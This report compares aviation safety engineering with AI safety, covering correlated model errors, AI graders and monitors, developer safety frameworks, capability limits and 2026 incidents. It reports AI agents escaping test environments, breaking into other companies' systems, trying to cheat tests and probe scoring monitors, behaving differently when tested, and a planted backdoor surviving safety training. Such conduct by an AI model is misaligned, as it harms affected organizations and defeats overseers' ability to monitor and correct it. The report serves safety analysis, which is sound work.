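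Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions. For example, if a model becomes so capable that people can't tell whether its answers are true, human raters will reward some convincing falsehoods. AI raters would help only if they could tell the difference, and Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the rater is much weaker than the model it rates.

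The more expensive methods share fewer weaknesses with these three, but a company that fears falling behind its rivals may not use them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop them instead. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only dangerous generalization could make both fail.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning, without measuring how often any of the methods fail together, and they call the analysis exploratory. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as free of the risks of deception and collusion, but in their text they name both as risks. They count a condition against a method if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, which could mean 1% or 90%. Some conditions are probably much more likely than others. If dangerous generalization is the most likely, debate and representation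 engineering could often fail together even though it is the only weakness they share.

Some experimental evidence suggests that standard safety methods can share a weakness. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a "backdoor", which made them misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against adversarial prompts all failed to remove it. But the researchers had planted the backdoor on purpose, so we can infer little from the experiment about how often such a problem would arise by itself.

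Dung and Mai also left out safeguards that don't depend on alignment training having worked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse at release. These safeguards might catch a badly aligned model, which is the purpose of defence in depth. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring requires 20% extra computing during development. The protection these safeguards add depends partly on whether the monitors, which are often language models themselves, make the same mistakes as the models they monitor.

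### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that hundreds of language models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other, Helm, to Stanford University. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

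| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

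Random guessing is a low standard, though. Many multiple-choice questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and people who fell for it would agree too. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the figures. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right one, and the researchers will count this as a shared error.

A mistaken answer key might therefore explain part of the most worrying result, that more accurate models had more errors in common. On Helm, the researchers' fitted equation gives about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. Shared origin mattered more on Hugging Face, where the same increase in accuracy added about five points, having the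 same maker added about seven, and having the same basic architecture added about eight.

Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), used a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each possible answer. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a third study, by Wenger and Kenett, in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Creative tasks have no answer key that could explain this resemblance.

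Shared errors can matter even when each firm picks its own model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of this agreement is reasonable, because an applicant with no relevant experience should do badly everywhere. But when one model underrates an applicant, the other firms' models may make the same mistake.

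Buying models from several companies is thus a weak form of design diversity, and it may become weaker as the models improve. The studies don't show how much weaker it is for safety, because they mostly tested knowledge, using models available by early 2025. Two models could give the same wrong answer to a history question and still differ in whether they deceive users.

### When one model checks another

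Developers use language models to grade other models' answers because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested graders whose own answers served as the answer key. Such a grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it gave the same answer itself.

Suppose a model and its grader each get 20% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 12%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the grader approves a wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions, so it misses 36% of the model's mistakes. If they chose the same wrong answer in only a third of those cases, the rate expected from random guessing, it would miss 20%.

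In the real data, graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Goel and colleagues likewise found that graders favour models similar to themselves. A developer that has its newest model graded by the previous version could therefore get a score that is too high or too low.

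Kim and colleagues recommend checking each grader against verified answers, separately for each model it grades. That works for a history quiz, but it's harder when nobody has a reliable answer, as may happen if a model's work becomes too advanced for people to judge.

Shared errors might do less harm in monitoring an AI agent for dangerous actions than in grading. A monitor has to recognize that a command is suspicious, and it may manage this even if it would have made the same mistake when carrying out the task itself. But monitors could also miss the same kinds of dangerous action, and adding more monitors with the same weakness would help very little. Running several companies' monitors on the same recorded misbehaviour and counting how often they all miss it would test this directly.

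### Who checks the developers

Several developers have published safety frameworks. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to identify in advance the capabilities that would create intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The frameworks also explain how test results affect decisions about developing or releasing a model.

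Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capabilities until it considers the risks sufficiently reduced. A model with "Critical" capabilities needs safeguards even during development.

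In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The rating brought stricter requirements, so the company was willing to reach an inconvenient conclusion about its own product. But OpenAI also defined Critical, collected the evidence and decided what safeguards would be enough.

OpenAI has since made the process more formal. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes full safety cases as a goal the company had not yet reached, partly because each increase in capability brings new and complicated behaviour. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move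 from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. These reviews could catch a problem before it affects people outside the company, but only if the safety case is updated as the model changes. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, for example, covered an earlier and weaker version of the software than the one that flew.

Governments have begun to require some of this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,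 whichever is higher. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the code of practice under the EU's Act. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Neither law requires a developer to wait for government approval before releasing a model, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must wait for a type certificate. The reports go to governments, not directly to other developers. California's emergency office is due to publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. Unlike airworthiness directives, which name the part and the repair, these summaries may be too general to help another company find the same fault in its own models.

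The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't rely on developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation for these tests.

Private assessors also need access, and OpenAI has started to let some work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations in the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, as well as the company's safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot includes a secure on-site workspace, talks with employees, and procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and there are cooling-off periods.

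These rules address some threats to an assessor's independence, but not its reliance on a developer's fees, which gives it a reason not to upset the developer. Even an unpaid assessor may soften its criticism if the developer can decline to invite it back. Letting a regulator choose the assessors, or guaranteeing their access by law, would reduce both pressures. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include testing, auditing and evaluators with access like an employee's, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

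Outside assessors still need employees who will explain what they are looking at. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of an incident. They argue that safety staff see risks first and must be able to discuss them with outside experts without fear. The letter gives their side, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, OpenAI could dismiss an outside investigator's main source of technical information.

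Accounts of OpenAI's in-house checks also conflict. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The board committee could be a stronger safeguard. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee can supposedly halt a release, and that directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when they make safety decisions.

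In both delegated certification and AI safety reviews, the company's own staff do most of the checking, and outsiders depend heavily on the company for information. But Boeing's checkers worked on behalf of an outside authority, the FAA, which could take the work back or refuse to certify the aircraft. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's own leaders, and if they reject its advice, the next check is a committee of the company's board, unless a government steps in.

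### A common yardstick for capability

Rules that apply to the most capable models need some way to tell which models those are. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits measured partly by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th piece before seeing it, then

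perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions bring the score closer to 1. The exponent in the perplexity formula is called the loss, and it ranks models in the same order. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be losses, because perplexity can't be less than 1.

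Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross each limit until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

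Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit.

He first objects that loss measures only pretraining and so misses improvements from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of a capability index.

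| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to manipulate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and would give up almost nothing by doing so. The third is that limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

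Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores depend on the data and on how a model divides text into pieces. A model that uses longer pieces makes fewer guesses, but each is harder. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful for tracking one company's models over time, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for many schemes to slow AI development. OpenAI's recent gains have come partly from better pretraining, so the company was at least proposing a limit that would restrict its own progress.

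Kaplan and Pachocki are closer than Kaplan's criticism suggests. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work within the companies and verify the results.

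A common limit based only on loss would have the same weakness at every company that adopted it, because each could make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning without coming closer to the limit. Using several measures helps if their weaknesses differ. A finished model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which could distort both its capability score and the test of whether it evades monitors. Loss is probably less exposed to this problem because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it is worth keeping as one of the measures.

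A shared standard can also go out of date. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Those models appear to fall outside the law's definition. Any other developer that learns to train strong models with less computing will benefit from the same gap.

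### Similar incidents, uncertain causes

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. eWeek also includes Meta, and concludes that such behaviour is a risk across the whole industry. The risk may be industry-wide, but the incidents could have had different causes. For example, one company might have left a network connection open by mistake, while another might have rewarded its agent for finishing a task by any available means.

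Flawed training environments are one plausible shared cause. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has several thousand environments in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. An agent that earns rewards by exploiting a flawed environment may learn to look for loopholes elsewhere. Other developers also use reinforcement learning, so their agents could learn the same habit. But Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that flawed environments contributed to the incidents at OpenAI or Meta.

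The companies could find out by comparing their investigations, including what each agent had practised, what instructions it had, and which systems it could reach. If they suspected flawed environments, each could train one copy of a model with the flawed exercises and another without, then give both the same tasks in a sealed test. A large difference between the copies at several companies would be good evidence of a common cause. If removing the exercises helped only at Anthropic, the others would have to look for a different explanation.

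## Whether aviation's route to safety can work for AI

Comparing investigations is routine in aviation but would be new for AI developers. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that anyone who works in the American aviation system can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Safety scientists then search the combined reports for patterns that come before accidents.

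AI developers could copy aviation's incident reporting with little risk of spreading a shared fault, since a report describes a failure and doesn't tell anyone how to build a model. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because there are so few frontier developers that the details of an unusual incident would often identify the company. A promise not to punish people who report could still work.

Other researchers would borrow more from safety-critical industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies of such industries to work out how to set up an American reporting system. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose documentation and liability rules based on those for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, because outsiders find it hard to verify AI developers' safety claims.

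Calls for an AI accident investigator grew after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The body could compel documents and testimony, but it would investigate only when clear triggers were met and would protect some confidential information. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent.

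### Why competition did not make flying more dangerous

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report by Will Hunt, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found a slow race to the top on safety among aviation companies that were adopting AI, according to Gupta's summary. Hunt had looked for a race to the bottom, in which competing companies cut spending on safety until one of them has a disaster. A crash makes people afraid of flying in general, so one company's failure costs its rivals money too, and the industry discourages competition over safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

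The 737 MAX crashes complicate the argument that market penalties make companies careful. Gupta's summary cites the crashes as proof that the market punishes mistakes heavily, through fines, lost contracts and damaged reputations. But Boeing made its mistakes while hurrying to compete with the A320neo, and the penalties came after 346 people had died. A penalty deters managers only if they expect the failure to happen and expect others to trace it to them.

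Rinehart (2026) makes a similar case for AI in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, arguing that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant that ignores instructions. But customers can't easily see whether a model would misbehave in a rare and dangerous situation, just as airlines couldn't see that MCAS relied on one sensor, so competition gives developers much less reason to fix such faults.

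Hunt also thought that aviation's rules would need rewriting before they could cover AI. In Fortune (2020), he explained that aircraft certification examines every possible input and output, which often doesn't work for AI models because many react differently to even a slight change in input. He gave the example of Andy Taylor of NATS, who wanted a computer-vision system to tell controllers when an aircraft had cleared the runway but was being slowed down because there were no requirements to design for.

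Aviation has mostly dealt with this problem by restricting its use of AI. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) report that the industry permits AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and bans machine learning during flight operations, though regulators plan to allow more. Aviation therefore can't offer AI developers a tested method for certifying machine learning.

### Downer: jets became reliable through use

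John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol and author of *Rational Accidents*, thinks other industries misunderstand why aviation is safe. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he points out that no test programme can demonstrate the one-in-a-billion failure rates that regulators require, yet airliners in service have usually been about as reliable as the regulators said.

He argues that the predictions are really based on the records of earlier aircraft rather than on tests. Regulators know how often those aircraft failed, check that the new design differs from them only slightly, and assume that it will perform about as well. Manufacturers make this possible by changing designs slowly. They put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised to save fuel.

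Manufacturers also study each failure and correct the design. Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* why this requires real failures. To make a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must anticipate whatever might happen in 10,000 hours. For a system ten times as reliable, they must anticipate events ten times as rare, and sooner or later they will miss one. Pressurization tests on the de Havilland Comet, an early jet, did not reveal how stress built up at the corners of its windows, and engineers learned this after two of the aircraft were lost.

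Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that broke with the usual design. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, a rate of 20 per million flights. The oldest 737s had 0.87 fatal hull losses per million. An aircraft as safe as those 737s would have had only about a 4% chance of a fatal crash in so few flights, so Downer is probably right that Concorde was more dangerous. With only one crash, it is hard to say by how much.

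He considers nuclear reactors a better guide to what happens when an industry can't follow aviation's route. About 400 were operating in 2011, in many different designs, so experience with one reactor taught people little about others. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, a much higher rate than official assessments predicted.

A weakness of Downer's account is that it has no clear definition of a "small change". He cites research by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is, but by that reasoning almost any successful innovation could count as small. MCAS was a small change to a very well-known aircraft, and it caused two crashes. Still, his main claim seems sound, because an industry that can't test for rare failures or wait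 for them to happen has no other obvious way to find them.

### Borrowed words and borrowed rituals

Some writers think AI developers have taken too little from older safety engineering. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies to AI seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, who with Knight tested whether separately written programs fail independently. One lesson is that reliable components don't guarantee a safe system. MCAS, for instance, did what its requirements specified. Another is that designers should assume their system will fail and show that they know how to respond. Dobbe also warns that safeguards tend to weaken under financial or political pressure.

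*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which discusses military uses of AI, accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods and terms with vague ones that make it easier to accept more risk. For example, a developer might call a document a safety case even though it doesn't meet the standard of evidence that the term implies in aviation.

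Critics in online AI safety forums have nearly the opposite worry, that developers will copy too much. Checklists suit work that people already understand well, and most AI research isn't like that. If staff have to follow a burdensome procedure that doesn't fit their work, they may start skipping steps, find that nothing bad happens, and come to see this as normal. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance. The worry is reasonable, since Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of the surgical checklist with hardly any effect on complications. But it is a reason to test a borrowed practice before making it compulsory. It doesn't count against incident reports or investigations, which don't require anyone to understand the work in advance.

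### How far AI meets aviation's conditions

Early airlines had many crashes to learn from. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, counts 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one per million miles flown. At that rate, a 1,000-mile trip had about a one in a thousand chance of ending in a fatal accident. These crashes killed people on board but did not threaten the industry or the public, so engineers could correct the faults and carry on. AI incidents have also been survivable so far, and Arnold and Llerena call the harm from the 2026 break-ins limited. People who disagree about AI risk disagree mainly about whether this will still be true of much more capable systems.

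Aviation also had millions of similar flights. AI meets this condition for everyday errors, because people have so many conversations with the same few models that a fault appearing once in a million conversations will soon show up. It doesn't meet the condition for the most dangerous situations, where frontier AI is more like Downer's reactors than like airliners. A company trains a more capable model only a few times a year, and may give it unusual access to computers or research only inside the company.

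AI most clearly lacks stable designs. Developers often replace their best model within months, and the new one is supposed to do things the old one couldn't. Experience with the old model may be little help in predicting how the new one behaves on those tasks. The recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning changes more slowly, so lessons about how training goes wrong may stay useful longer than measurements of any one model. For example, a finding that flawed practice environments teach agents to cheat could remain useful for years.

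AI has no equivalent of aviation's independent accident investigations. The NTSB, an independent agency, must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States (*Annual Report to Congress*, 2025). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers under its own Safety and Security Committee and would publish a technical report. Researchers later said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A Republican senator sent the company sixteen questions with a deadline but no subpoena. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions an official investigation by Alabama. A state prosecutor may be able to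 demand records but, unlike an accident investigator, tries to establish who is to blame.

Several bills would narrow this gap. PYMNTS describes proposals to make developers report critical safety incidents to the US Commerce Department. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November bill that would set up a standing board.

Governments have some of the power over AI models that aviation regulators have to ground a fleet. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale. In the United States, DW reports that President Trump ordered federal reviews in June 2026 of the most powerful systems before their release, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Such requests work only as long as companies agree to them. The Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and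 *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes an emergency authority in another bill, the FRONTIER Act.

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off for every user at once, which makes it easier to withdraw than an aircraft. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Regulators also need to know when to use their power to take a product out of service. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but chose not to.

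The last condition is that hazards don't adapt to the safeguards. Ice and metal fatigue don't change in response to inspections, so a repair that works this year will usually work next year. An AI agent, however, may adapt to a safeguard. Arnold and Llerena cite a report by METR, the non-profit evaluator, which found that hundreds of coordinated agents took part in the OpenAI incident. The agents were trying to cheat on a test and tried to learn more about the automated scoring system in case it caught them. Good results from a monitor may therefore mean either that agents are behaving well or that they have found a way around it.

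Aviation faces hijackers and bombers who adapt, and it keeps many of its defences against them secret, but it publishes nearly everything about technical faults. AI developers face both kinds of problem at once. If they publish exactly how a monitor works, other companies can improve it, but attackers can study it and future models may train on the description.

### If the first serious failure cannot be corrected

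In the earlier example of an industry with hidden faults, a uniform fleet had one crash before investigators fixed everything, while a fleet of ten different designs had ten. The uniform fleet's whole advantage was in avoiding later crashes. If nobody could recover from the first crash, the two industries would be equally badly off, each with a 63% chance of a crash in the first year.

A uniform industry can still do better if its faults give some warning. Suppose each fault causes ten minor incidents for every catastrophe, in random order, and investigators fix the fault after the first event of either kind. With one shared design, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 1/11, or 9%. Ten designs have ten faults, and each of them must give a warning in time. The chance that at least one doesn't is

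1 − (10/11)¹⁰ = 61%

If investigators recognize only one warning in ten, these figures rise to 50% and 99.9%. Ten MD-11 bearings failed before the crash at Louisville, so overlooked warnings are a realistic possibility.

This is a good argument for sharing incident data and taking small incidents seriously, but a weaker one for making every developer use the same methods. The calculation assumes that ten developers have ten separate faults, although they already train their models in similar ways and may have many of the same faults. If so, pooling their incident reports would bring much of the benefit without making their methods more alike.

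The calculation also fails if a fault gives no warning. A model that behaved well until it was able to escape control would produce no minor incidents to investigate, so the safeguards would have to work the first time. Reactor designers are in roughly the same position, and Downer's advice for reactors carries over fairly well. He wants regulators to study how bad an accident could be as well as how likely it is, and to plan for it. He objects to building several reactors on one site, because an accident at one can disable the others. For AI, similar thinking would favour limiting what any one model can reach and rehearsing what to do if the safeguards fail.

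It would also shift effort from learning after release to gathering evidence before release, and the means of doing so are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers. It found that the framework specified measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessor institutions much less fully than its other parts, and most of what the system would need to work did not yet exist.

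### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams, and the practices that help human crews might help these teams too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several of these practices in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager who divided the work among eight coders.

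The researchers set two conflicting goals. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that met the first goal had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

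Teams of agents usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. The team's score was about 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 points lower with two less capable models.

Agents in teams tended to work only on their assigned part. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The researchers estimated how much each change to the team raised the safety score across five models, and how much of that gain came from agents testing the program, noticing the problem and trying to fix it.

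| Compared with an ordinary team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document alone helped modestly, and not with every model. It seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them check the finished program.

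Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety.

A second task, involving a program that recommends news articles, gave similar results for most of the changes, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview only on the news task would have badly misjudged it on the medical one. Combining the lead and the document again worked best, though Opus 4.6 fell 8 points short of a single agent. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command brought Opus 4.1 teams above the single-agent level.

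All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model judged their actions from their transcripts. The sepsis score also rewards caution without limit, since a program that treated everyone would get full marks. The experiment therefore shows how to make a team choose safety over cost, but it doesn't show that the team would notice a danger a single agent would miss.

It does offer a useful warning about copying CRM. A cockpit already has a captain who is responsible for the whole flight, and the usual problem was that others didn't challenge him. More mutual criticism helps with that problem, but the AI teams needed somebody in charge, because nobody felt responsible for the whole program. A developer that copied CRM because it worked for airlines would have chosen the wrong remedy and discovered the mistake only by testing it.

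### Sharing some practices and keeping others different

Developers could compromise by sharing incident data, investigations and basic procedures, but keeping their final safeguards and evaluation methods different. Basic procedures might include making one person or agent responsible for the safety of a whole system, or checking that a test environment is sealed before each run. These take little effort, and developers can change them quickly if they turn out to be wrong. A final safeguard is the last thing between a mistake and serious harm, so a weakness in every company's final safeguards would be much more dangerous.

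The benefit of using different monitors depends on whether they vary between developers or within each one. Suppose two monitors, A and B, each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If half of the developers use A and half use B, every developer still misses 5%. The industry is less likely to fail all at once, but this helps little if one failure anywhere is a catastrophe. If every developer instead runs both monitors on every action, each developer misses only 0.25%, provided that the monitors fail independently. Even if B misses half of the actions that A misses, the figure is 2.5%.

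Airbus uses variety in this second way, giving every airline the same pair of dissimilar computers. AI developers could likewise agree on a standard combination of dissimilar safeguards. The best version of the compromise may therefore involve more standardization than first appears.

Differences between companies still help in some cases. An attacker who finds a way past one company's monitor may not get past another's. If one company discovers that its evaluations were faulty, others with different methods can check its models. If all developers used one public test, they would be tempted to train their models to pass it. They could publish a common set of tests for comparison while outside assessors kept other tests private.

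The most practical objection to a second monitor is that it takes more computing to run and building it may take scarce researchers away from improving the first. As with diverse software, the money might be better spent on one very good version. A company that fears falling behind will be tempted to drop the second monitor, especially if it seldom catches anything.

Encouraging variety could also lead some companies to keep a worse monitor just to be different. Developers could limit this by agreeing on a minimum level of performance and letting each company choose how to reach it. But they would need a trustworthy way to measure performance, because a poor measure would become another shared fault, like aviation's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

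The hardest objection to answer is that different safeguards may fail together anyway. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' reasoning about redundancy does not perfectly predict how it will work in practice. Aircraft have more engines than they need, for example, but birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on another more likely. Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, so two monitors built on them could share a blind spot that neither company knows about.

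Testing both monitors on recorded misbehaviour would reveal some shared blind spots, but not for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has recorded yet. A second safeguard that works differently from the first is safer. Cutting an agent's network connection, for instance, doesn't depend on any model detecting that something is wrong.
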